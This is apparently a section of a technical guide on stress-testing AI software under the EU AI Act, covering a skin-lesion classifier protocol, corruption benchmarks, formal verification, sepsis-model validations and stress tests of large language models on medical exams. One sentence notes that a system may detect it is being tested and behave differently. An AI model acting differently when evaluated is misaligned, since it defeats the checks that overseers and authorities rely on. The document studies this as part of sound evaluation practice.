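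Each condition then needs a test with a defined strength that a tester can reproduce. For example, the test could specify "motion blur as strong as in the worst 5% of photographs from 20 family practices" rather than "blurred photographs", which is too vague.

A stress test can measure the model's performance or the consistency of its answers. To measure performance, the company compares sensitivity in normal and changed conditions, which requires labels. To measure consistency, it makes a change that should not affect the answer and counts how often the answer changes anyway. The consistency test needs no labels, so the company can use thousands of ordinary photographs without waiting for biopsies, but it cannot show whether the original answer was right.

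ISO's draft requires the provider to fix and justify the tolerance before the assessment, in line with Article 9's "prior defined" thresholds. The provider can set it by working back from the acceptance threshold. If the software normally finds 92% of melanomas and must find at least 85%, it can lose seven percentage points. The provider should apply this limit to each condition separately. If one photograph in ten is blurred, sensitivity on blurred photographs could fall to 22% before the overall figure dropped below 85%, and patients with blurred photographs would bear nearly all the harm.

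The Spanish supervisory agency's non-binding guide to robustness is looser on this point. AESIA (2025) recommends six steps: set objectives and metrics, plan the experiments, run them, analyse the results, interpret them, and decide. If the system falls short, the provider may revise the metrics, the experiments or the analysis, and repeat the process until the system meets the objectives. This is reasonable during development, but in the final test it would defeat the purpose of fixing a threshold in advance. If the system fails the final test, the provider should change the software and test it on new cases against the same tolerance.

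Conditions also occur together, and can then reduce accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. ISO's draft therefore requires tests of each disturbance alone, where possible, and of "meaningful combinations". Testing every combination is rarely feasible. *SKINOPATHY AI* (2026), on a smartphone system for eye screening, proposes to compare results across three classes of phone, four kinds of lighting, six skin types and three age groups, among other factors. These four alone give 216 combinations, and in a trial of ordinary size most would contain no patients with the disease. The company has to choose combinations that are common or dangerous, such as an old phone in a dim room.

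Finally, the company reports the result for every condition, including the worst one. An average can look acceptable because good results in easy conditions make up for a failure in a difficult one.

### Kinds of stress test

Tests with degraded inputs are the easiest to run. The company takes photographs with known diagnoses and digitally blurs, darkens or compresses them, or adds noise. Each degraded photograph is compared with its original, so any difference in the result comes from the degradation. ISO calls the two photographs a minimal pair. Digital blur only imitates the effect of a moving hand, though, so the company needs separate evidence to show whether the results carry over to real use.

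Testing a model for new sites, devices and populations requires new data. In *DermAI*, Bezerra, Thyago and colleagues (2025) used a smartphone app to photograph skin lesions during routine consultations, covering several devices and a wide range of skin tones. In preliminary experiments, models trained on public datasets failed to generalise to these photographs, and further training on local data improved them. Such a comparison can show that performance has dropped without showing why, because a new clinic may have different cameras, patients and diagnostic habits all at once. To isolate the effect of the camera, a developer would have to photograph the same lesions with both the old and the new camera.

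Whether a failure at a new site counts as a defect depends on the system's intended purpose. ISO gives the example of a speech recognition system designed for the German spoken in Germany. Its intended domain includes background noise but not Austrian German. Poor results on Austrian German therefore don't make the system defective, but users in Austria would want to know about them.

The company also tests the software on difficult subgroups, meaning patients who fall within the intended purpose but for whom it may work less well. *CAMEO* (2026), a study of fairness in skin diagnosis, explains how a classifier can learn from the healthy skin around a lesion. If the training photographs show one diagnosis more often on light skin, the model may treat skin tone as evidence for that diagnosis. Tests on balanced data from the same source don't reveal the problem. Subgroup results also show how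 overall sensitivity depends on the mix of patients. If sensitivity for melanoma is 90% on light skin and 70% on dark skin, overall sensitivity would be 89% at a clinic where 5% of melanoma patients have dark skin and 80% at one where half do.

Some changes should not alter the software's answer. Clinicians tend to place a ruler beside lesions that worry them, so a model can learn that rulers indicate cancer, as *CAMEO* points out. The company can photograph each lesion with and without a ruler and count how often the answer changes. The company could also rotate the photograph or change the file name.

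The tester has to be sure that the change is irrelevant. AESIA describes a system that identifies false reports, and suggests altering 5% of the words in each report at random to see whether the classification stays the same. But removing a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a report, in which case the classification may need to change. A good test set also includes changes that should affect the result, such as editing a melanoma out of a photograph, because software that gives the same score regardless could otherwise appear robust.

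Missing inputs are common when software combines photographs with medical records. One public dataset of smartphone photographs, described in *GAMF-Net* (2026), has up to 21 clinical variables for each lesion, and a busy practice will often leave some blank. The company can delete each field in turn and measure the effect. It can also make components fail on purpose, for example by cutting the connection to the record system while the software analyses a photograph. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) includes such controlled faults among the checks it derives from Article 15, alongside backup components and a way to hand control to a human.

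Declining to answer may be the safest response to a bad input, but the company then has to count how often the software declines. Otherwise the software could pass a blur test by rejecting every difficult photograph and scoring well on the rest.

Some dangerous events are too rare or too harmful to wait for, so testers simulate them. If the forklift's emergency brake fails in one encounter with a hidden worker in a million, ordinary simulation would need about 100 million runs to observe 100 failures. Multilevel splitting, one of the methods in ISO's draft, reaches rare failures through a series of less rare steps:

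P(collision) = P(within 3 m) × P(within 2 m, given within 3 m) × … × P(contact, given the last step).

The simulator copies the runs that reach one level and continues them with small variations towards the next. If there are six steps, each with a probability of one in ten, a few thousand runs per step can give a usable estimate of a one-in-a-million probability. The estimate depends on the simulator, so it doesn't account for crouching workers if the simulated workers never crouch.

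Overload tests measure what happens when too many requests arrive at once. In AESIA's example, a provider of software that ranks employees for promotion measures how long each evaluation takes and how many the system can process per second, because a late score could harm someone's place in the ranking. With the skin-lesion software, the danger is that the server times out and leaves the result blank, which a doctor could mistake for an all-clear.

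### Corruption error, then and now

Hendrycks and Dietterich created the best-known benchmark for degraded images in 2019. They applied 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 categories. For classifier f, let E(s,c) be the share of wrong answers under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

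CE(c) = [sum of E(s,c) for f over s = 1 to 5] / [the same sum for AlexNet].

A classifier's errors on each corruption are measured relative to those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, because some corruptions are harder than others. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these relative errors over all 15 corruptions. ResNet-50, a later network, had an mCE of 76.7%, but its results ranged from 57% for changes in brightness to 89% for blur like that of frosted glass.

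A classifier can get a better mCE simply by being more accurate on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also defined a relative version, which counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

relative CE(c) = [sum of (E(s,c) − E(clean)) for f] / [the same sum for AlexNet].

On clean images, the error rate fell from 43.5% for AlexNet to 23.9% for ResNet-50. The newer network made fewer mistakes overall, but the relative measure barely changed, so it was no better at withstanding corruption.

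An average over corruptions also depends on which corruptions the benchmark includes. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) defines two corruptions as overlapping if networks that are robust to one tend to be robust to the other. Several overlapping kinds of noise can therefore dominate an average. The 2019 set also includes snow and frost, which have little relevance to a system used in a doctor's surgery.

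Medical benchmarks have kept the method and changed the details. *MedMNIST-C* (2024) follows earlier work on skin cancer in using balanced error, which gives each class equal weight however rare it is. With two classes,

balanced error = 1 − (sensitivity + specificity) / 2.

It also reports how much this error rises from clean to corrupted images. In the example where blur seemed to improve statistical accuracy, balanced error rises from 0.10 to 0.225, which reveals the failure. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced MediMeta-C, a set of higher-resolution medical images with seven corruptions at five severities. Researchers still use it, for instance in *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026), but its main image types don't include photographs of skin.

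Such scores are more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether to release a product. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) treats a model's average rank as only a coarse signal and also plots performance by type of corruption and severity. The skin-lesion company needs the same breakdown, with separate figures for sensitivity and specificity.

### What sampling and proof can establish

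All these tests use samples, so they can't show that failures never happen. If the software handles n randomly chosen cases without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate p is the value for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or about 3/n. After 3,000 cases without a failure, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1% for cases drawn in the same way.

Formal verification can sometimes rule them out. It treats the network as a mathematical function and asks whether any input in a defined region breaks a rule. In Part 2 of the series, ISO (2023) lists three possible outcomes: a proof that the rule holds, a counterexample, or an inconclusive result. A typical rule for image software is

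f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

meaning that no change smaller than ε alters the answer for photograph x. A proof covers every image in the region, including those no tester would think of trying.

But a proof covers only a tiny fraction of possible images. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are about 10^362,500 possible images. If each number may change by one step up or down, a proof covers up to about 10^71,800 images around a single photograph, far more than anyone could sample. It does not cover the next patient's photograph, or a picture of the same mole from another camera, which changes many pixels by much more than one step.

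The proof also shows only that the answer stays the same, so if the software misses a melanoma in the original photograph, it will miss it in all the neighbouring ones too. The proof applies only to the network as analysed. A phone version that uses less precise arithmetic may behave differently, so ISO's draft Part 3 tells providers to check that such conversions don't breach the thresholds.

ISO calls a rule local if it covers only inputs close to a given one, and global if it covers all possible inputs. Global rules are practical when each input has a clear meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance, where engineers can specify the valid range of every value. A lender might try to prove that its model never lowers an applicant's credit score when only their income rises. Nobody can write such a rule for recognizing melanoma from pixels, because that would require a mathematical definition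 of what a melanoma looks like.

The draft Part 3 covers statistical methods, which can search much more widely than a proof but guarantee nothing about the cases they miss. The draft treats a system as robust if the measured loss is below the threshold. As with acceptance thresholds, the company should instead apply the limit to the confidence bound, which here is the upper bound on the loss. Voting on the draft closed in April 2026, and ISO still lists it as under development. Like the rest of the series, it covers only neural networks.

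### A protocol for the skin-lesion software

This example of a short protocol uses invented numbers. In normal conditions, the software finds 276 of 300 melanomas (92% sensitivity) and leaves 800 of 1,000 harmless lesions unflagged (80% specificity). The company needs at least 85% sensitivity and, after weighing the consequences of errors, at least 77.5% specificity. It therefore allows a loss of up to seven percentage points in sensitivity and 2.5 in specificity under each test condition, and records these limits before testing.

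The plan contains four tests:

- **Blur:** The company adds motion blur to the same photographs, as strong as in the worst 5% of a sample from family practices.
- **Another camera:** Staff at specialist clinics photograph 200 melanomas and 1,000 harmless lesions with both the recommended camera and a cheaper phone.
- **Darker skin:** The company collects photographs of 60 melanomas and 600 harmless lesions on dark skin, none of them from patients in the main test.
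- **Missing field:** The company deletes the patient's age from every record in the main test.

If the software rejects a photograph of a melanoma, that counts as a miss. The software passes a test only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on each loss is within the limit. When the same lesions appear in both conditions, let b be the number of melanomas the software finds only in the normal version and c the number it finds only in the changed version. The bound is then approximately

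(b − c)/n + 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

In the blur test, b is 18 and c is 6, so the measured loss is 12 out of 300, or four points, and the upper bound is 6.7 points. If the blurred photographs had come from 300 different patients, the same percentages would have given an upper bound of 8.0 points, which is a fail. The bound is lower here because using the same lesions twice removes the variation between patients.

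| Condition | Sensitivity | Upper bound on loss (limit 7) | Specificity | Upper bound on loss (limit 2.5) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92% | – | 80% | – | – |
| Blur | 88% | 6.7 | 81% | 0.6 | Pass |
| Another camera | 83% | 13.1 | 79.5% | 2.0 | Fail |
| Darker skin | 90% | 8.9 | 81% | 2.4 | Fail |
| Age missing | 94% | −0.3 | 66% | 15.9 | Fail |

Sensitivity falls by an average of only 3.25 points over the four tests, but by nine points in the worst one, which uses the cheaper phone. A company that reported the average alone could present the software as robust.

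The three failures need different remedies. The software does seem to perform worse with the cheaper phone, so the company can exclude that phone from the intended purpose or retrain the model on photographs taken with it. On darker skin, the measured loss is small and the problem is lack of evidence. The same 90% sensitivity would have passed with a larger sample, such as 126 of 140 melanomas found. Without the patient's age, the software finds slightly more melanomas but raises many more false alarms, which a test of sensitivity alone would have missed. The simplest remedy is probably to have the software ask for the age before it gives a result.

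If the company retrains the model, it has to repeat all four tests, because retraining that improves performance with one camera can worsen it on blurred photographs or darker skin.

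## Whether stress tests predict performance in use

Suppose the company retrains its skin-lesion software and repeats the four stress tests, and the software passes them all. A clinic that reads the results may conclude that the software will work well on its own patients. That conclusion follows only if the tested conditions resemble those in the clinic, the metric tracks what matters to patients, and the company hasn't tuned the software to the tests. Research on image classifiers, hospital software and large language models has found cases where each of these conditions failed.

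### Equal models that diverge under stress

Developers usually test a model first on data from the same source as its training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process "underspecified" if it can produce many models that do equally well on such data. Which model the developer gets depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting values. The conflict ratio measures how such models disagree about individual people, while D'Amour and colleagues asked how the models behave in new conditions.

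Researchers trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. The models' accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs showed no clear relation to its accuracy under any type of corruption, such as pixelation, and models that handled one type well did not reliably handle another.

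The same thing happened with medical images. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, again changing only the seed, and tested them on a camera type absent from the training data. The models' AUROCs varied more on that camera than on the ordinary test set. Two models with nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one. Ten models for skin conditions also varied in accuracy on one of the darker skin types by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), though this evidence is weaker and D'Amour and colleagues call it exploratory.

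A stress test result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested, not to the method used to train it. The skin-lesion company has to repeat its stress tests each time it retrains the software, even if it uses the same photographs and code.

### How far results carry over to new conditions

Real changes of setting often reduce accuracy. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets in which the training and test data differ as they might in practice. The tasks include finding tumours in tissue from an unfamiliar hospital and judging the sentiment of reviews by new users. One model that classifies land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas but only 32.8% in Africa.

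WILDS can't show how often a change of setting lowers performance, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which performance fell substantially. They also describe real shifts that caused no appreciable drop.

They warn that models can withstand artificial corruptions and still fail on real changes, so passing a test on digitally blurred photographs is weak evidence that a model will work in a new clinic. The test may still be good evidence of how the model handles real blur. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on artificially blurred images improved results on naturally blurry photographs.

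The best evidence for optimism comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, whose experiments involved more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary data against its accuracy on shifted data. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a line of the form

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On satellite images from later years, the line explained 98% of the variation between models.

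Such a line helps a clinic choose between products, but the products may still do worse in the clinic than in the test. For instance, if a is 1 and b is −0.5, a model with 95% accuracy on ordinary data falls to 87% and one with 90% falls to 78%, so the better model stays ahead though both lose accuracy. Estimating a and b requires testing many models on labelled cases from the new setting, and a clinic about to buy its first product has no such results.

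Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, including one in medicine. In Camelyon17, a dataset of breast cancer tissue from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy on ordinary data had accuracies ranging from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a hospital not included in their training data. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and scanned the tissue.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, examined the same data more closely by comparing versions of a model trained for different lengths of time. In nearly all cases, the versions that did better on ordinary data tended to do worse at the new hospital. They found similar patterns, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. They argue that earlier studies missed these patterns by comparing too narrow a range of models.

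An inverse relation can arise when a clue is useful in one setting and misleading in another. A ruler in the photograph is such a clue if specialists measure only the lesions that worry them and family doctors measure every mole. The more a model relies on the ruler, the better it does on the specialists' photographs and the more false alarms it raises for family doctors. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can also reverse the usual relation. However, Teney and colleagues saw only small differences in ordinary accuracy under standard training, so their result is mainly a reason not to choose between good models by ordinary accuracy alone.

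*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) found that doing well on one shifted dataset does not reliably predict doing well on another. The study used language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each model was trained on one dataset and tested on seven others. After removing the part of the results that ordinary accuracy explained, the researchers found that doing well on one shifted dataset went with doing well on another for some models, but the relation was negative for others. One model scored 86.0% on one shifted dataset and 49.7%, about the level of guessing, on another. The models had at most 32 billion parameters and did only one kind of task, so larger models may be more consistent. For the skin-lesion company, a cautious reading is that passing the blur test is weak evidence that its model will work with a new camera.

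### A metric that rewarded the doctors' own suspicions

External validation tests a system on patients outside its developer's data, ideally with independent evaluators. The best-known case concerns sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs and kills quickly without treatment. Hundreds of hospitals used a model sold by Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, to repeatedly score patients' risk of sepsis.

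In 2021, Wong, Singh and other researchers published a validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At the alert threshold they tested, the model flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis.

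Much of the gap came from different definitions of success. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used clinical criteria and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis wasn't clinically meaningful.

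Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses because it would reduce false positives, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. At a higher threshold, the model would also miss more cases, and changing the threshold can't improve its AUROC.

A later study of 77,000 adults at the same institution found that the model's performance depended on when its scores were taken. Its AUROC was 0.87 over the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when the study used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.53, barely better than chance, with only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. According to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024), the researchers suspect that the model picked up signs of the doctors'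 own suspicion, such as tests and treatments. A stress test that used the whole stay could have covered every kind of hospital and still approved a model that added nothing to what doctors already knew.

One external validation doesn't establish how well a model will perform elsewhere either. AUROCs for this first version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across studies, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

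### The second sepsis model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems, starting when each system switched to it. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites of its own.

| Health system | AUROC | Score that gives 60% sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Sepsis cases left out |
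|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% | 20.0% |

This time, external testing supported the developer's figures. The new model beat the old one at every site, and its AUROC fell by only about 0.01 to 0.03 when Wong and colleagues counted just the scores from before clinicians first acted on a suspicion of sepsis.

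But a clinic couldn't have taken its decision threshold from another site. To find 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed one of 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more than 40% of its cases, even though the model ranked patients reasonably well at both sites. Each health system had also adjusted the model to its own past patients before using it, so the study doesn't show how the unadjusted product performs.

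The exclusions in the last column affect the sensitivity. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases. If they count as misses, since the model gave no usable warning, sensitivity there falls from 60% to about 42%.

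The study also began after the new model went live. The model's alerts may have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis. That could make the model look more accurate than it was. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely.

### Medical exams as stress tests

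High scores on medical exams can give the impression that large general-purpose models are ready for use with patients. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) stress-tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using multiple-choice questions that pair a short case description with a medical image.

Gu and colleagues first removed the images from the questions. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*, so a model could do well on many of the *JAMA* questions without seeing the image. The researchers then selected 175 questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer from the text alone. Without the image, GPT-5 still got 37.7% right, when guessing would give 20%. An older model, GPT-4o, got 3.4% because it usually refused to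 answer. A metric that counts only correct answers penalises such refusals, although a doctor would prefer them to a confident guess about a missing image.

When Gu and colleagues withheld the image and replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, GPT-5's accuracy dropped to 20%, so it had probably been relying on familiar combinations of questions and options to guess correctly. They also swapped the image in each of 40 questions for one that made a different option correct, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%.

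These results undermine the use of an exam score as a measure of how well a model reads medical images. Some questions were also publicly available online, so the models may have been trained on them. But the results don't show that the models ignore images. GPT-5 did much better with the image than without it, and shuffling the options while the image was present didn't reduce its accuracy. Its accuracy was still well above chance after the swap, and Gu and colleagues concede that some replacement images may have been harder to read.

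Even if a system has never been exposed to a test's questions, it can become tuned to the test when developers choose the settings that score best on it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods for stopping image classifiers from relying on misleading clues. The researchers chose the best settings on one set of data and then measured the results on another. Scores on the first set significantly overestimated scores on the second, partly because most of the datasets used for selection had only two examples of each rare group.

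The skin-lesion company would make the same mistake if it tried 20 versions of its software on the 60 melanomas in its darker-skin test and reported the best score. Even if every version had a true sensitivity of 85% in this group and their errors were independent, there would be a 58% chance that the best score was at least 93% (56 of 60). A system may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which is mainly a problem for authorities that check a provider's claims.

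### Consistency across repeated tries

A system can also pass a test on one try and fail it on the next. An ordinary image classifier normally gives the same score each time it receives the same file, but a large language model usually generates its answer partly at random. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google benchmark of 544 easy questions that measures the effect of this randomness. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each consisting of four close variants of one task, such as counting the mugs in a picture.

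Kelly and colleagues asked each question six times. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4).

With one wrong answer in six, this is 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the results for the four variants gives the chance that all 16 tries in a family are right. A model with a single wrong answer in the 24 tries at a family therefore has a single-try accuracy of 96% and a consistency score of 33%.

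The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their consistency scores averaged 86%. Some of the other models fell much further:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% |
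| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8% | 44.7% |

Newer models are more reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra scored only one point higher than GPT-6 Astra on a single try but nine points higher in consistency, and Claude Fable 5.2 gained 24 points over its predecessor. Visual perception is still the main weakness, accounting for 73% of wrong answers. More reasoning raised the consistency of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks.

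If each patient gets one answer, single-try accuracy is a better guide than the 86% to the share of patients such a model would serve correctly. Consistency matters when a task has many steps that all have to be right, or when a doctor photographs the same mole twice and expects the same result. The consistency score also depends on how errors are spread. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, it would get all 16 tries right only about 70% of the time. Its score is higher because it tends to fail the same questions every time, and asking again wouldn't correct those errors.

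The questions aren't a sample of everyday use either, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. They didn't test people's consistency, but people answered the original question in each family correctly 91% of the time on a single try.

Models show a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses on medical questions. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max on cases with added noise, contradictions or emotional content. GPT-5's score fell by 39% under emotional stress. It was also the only model to abandon a correct judgement when given contradictory information, which it did in five of 40 cases. All four models judged urgency equally well, and the added material hardly affected those judgements. Gu and colleagues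 found that newer models did only modestly better under stress. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so its failures are a poor guide to current models.

### What a stress test can refute

A stress test can be useful even if passing it proves little. D'Amour and colleagues treat a stress test as an attempt to falsify a "contract", an explicit statement of how the model should behave. If the company claims that its software finds at least 85% of melanomas on any supported phone, a clearly lower rate on one supported phone refutes the claim. Passing on any number of phones would not prove it, because the software may do worse on the next one.

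A failed stress test shows that software falls below a threshold only if it fails by a wide enough margin. In the protocol described earlier, the software found 166 of 200 melanomas with the cheaper phone, or 83%. Software with a true sensitivity of 85% would do that badly or worse about one time in four. The result was reason enough not to approve the phone, but it did not prove that sensitivity was below 85%. If the software had found only 160, the company could have concluded that it was, at the 5% significance level.

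Passing a stress test is also stronger evidence when the test was likely to expose a fault. Testing software on a new camera that has caused trouble for similar products is harder than testing it on images with slight digital blur, so a clinic has more reason to trust software that passes the camera test.

### Local validation and staged release

Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals validate the sepsis model on their own patients. For the skin-lesion software, a group of family practices could begin with silent testing, in which the software scores real patients but doctors don't see the results, so it can't influence referrals or mislead anyone with a dangerous error. Wong and colleagues couldn't test both sepsis models silently side by side because the hospitals already depended on the alerts, but practices that have never used such software don't have this problem.

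Silent testing measures specificity and the rate of rejected photographs much better than it measures sensitivity. If 1% of patients have melanoma, 2,000 patients include only about 20 cases, and if the software finds 18 of them, that shows only that its sensitivity is above about 72%. The other 1,980 patients are enough to estimate specificity to within about two percentage points, and a few hundred photographs would show whether the software rejects too many. The practices would still have to rely on the company's larger trial for sensitivity and check that their patients and cameras resemble those in it. They would also have to follow up patients whom nobody referred, to find melanomas that both the doctor and the software missed.

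A staged release limits the harm if the evidence is wrong. Suppose the software's true sensitivity in ordinary practices is 70% instead of the 85% the company expects. Among the first 2,000 patients, it would miss about three more melanomas than expected, but the company would have only a 39% chance of detecting the shortfall at the 5% significance level. After 10,000 patients, that chance would be about 97%, but the software would have missed about 15 more melanomas than expected. The company can reduce the number of melanomas that go undetected by requiring doctors to examine every patient independently until enough results are in.

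## Kinds of distribution shift and drift

Silent testing and a staged release show a practice how well the skin-lesion software works in its first months. Three years later, the practice may be using the same software with new phones and older patients. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a system was developed and tested on and the data it receives in use. Drift is distribution shift that arises over time after release.

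### Inputs, labels and the link between them

Let X stand for everything the software receives about a patient, such as the photograph and the patient's age, and Y for the label, here whether the lesion is a melanoma. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and it factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y).

P(Y|X) is the probability that a lesion with a given appearance is a melanoma. P(X|Y) describes what melanomas, or harmless moles, look like. Researchers define the main kinds of shift by which of these terms changes.

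| Kind | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | More patients are elderly, but a lesion of a given appearance at a given age is as likely to be a melanoma as before |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | Melanoma becomes more common, but melanomas look the same |
| Concept drift | P(Y\|X) | Possibly P(X) | Pathologists revise their criteria, so some lesions they used to call harmless now count as melanoma |

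These kinds overlap. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that label shift usually changes P(Y|X) too. For example, when melanoma becomes more common, a lesion of a given appearance is more likely to be melanoma. The term "concept drift" is clearer if reserved for changes in P(Y|X) that a change in prevalence doesn't explain.

However, usage varies. According to *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), Moreno-Torres and colleagues first tried to standardise the terms in 2012, but new ones have appeared since. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in P(X,Y). A provider that promises to monitor for concept drift therefore has to say which change it means.

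### Label shift and the declared figure

Label shift can change a declared figure even if the software performs exactly as before. In the earlier example, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity had a precision of 8.3% when 1% of people were ill. If prevalence rises to 5%, 500 of 10,000 people are ill. The test finds 450 of them and raises 950 false alarms, so its precision is 450/1,400, or 32.1%. In general, if π is the prevalence,

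precision = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)].

| | 1% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 8.3% | 32.1% |
| Ill people among those given the all-clear | 1 in 892 | 1 in 172 |

An alert is now nearly four times as likely to be right, but an all-clear is about five times as likely to be wrong. If a provider declares only the 32% precision it measured in specialist clinics, family doctors may find that eleven in twelve alerts are false. The provider should state the prevalence alongside the precision. It should also declare sensitivity and specificity, so that each practice can calculate the precision for its own patients.

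A rise in prevalence can also hide a real decline in the test's performance. If sensitivity dropped to 60% while prevalence rose to 5%, precision would be 24%, still about three times the original figure, although the test would miss 40% of ill people.

Predicted probabilities also become too low when prevalence rises. If it rises from 1% to 5%, the odds that a given lesion is a melanoma increase by a factor of (0.05/0.95) / (0.01/0.99), or about 5.2. A lesion to which the software still assigns a 2% risk now has a real risk of 9.6%. With a decision threshold of 2%, the software would fail to flag some lesions with a risk of almost one in ten.

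Sensitivity and specificity stay the same only if P(X|Y) does. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues note in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that after a celebrity's diagnosis, people with fewer symptoms or none may seek a check-up. The melanomas in the photographs would then be smaller and at an earlier stage on average, and the software would probably miss more of them.

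### Sudden, gradual and seasonal change

In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the University of Michigan Hospital switched off its sepsis alerts, which came from Epic's first sepsis model. The model later performed poorly in external validation there. Finlayson and colleagues attribute the spurious alerts to a change in the hospital's patients, which altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Many patients now had a fever because of a virus. Both P(X) and P(Y|X) had changed within weeks.

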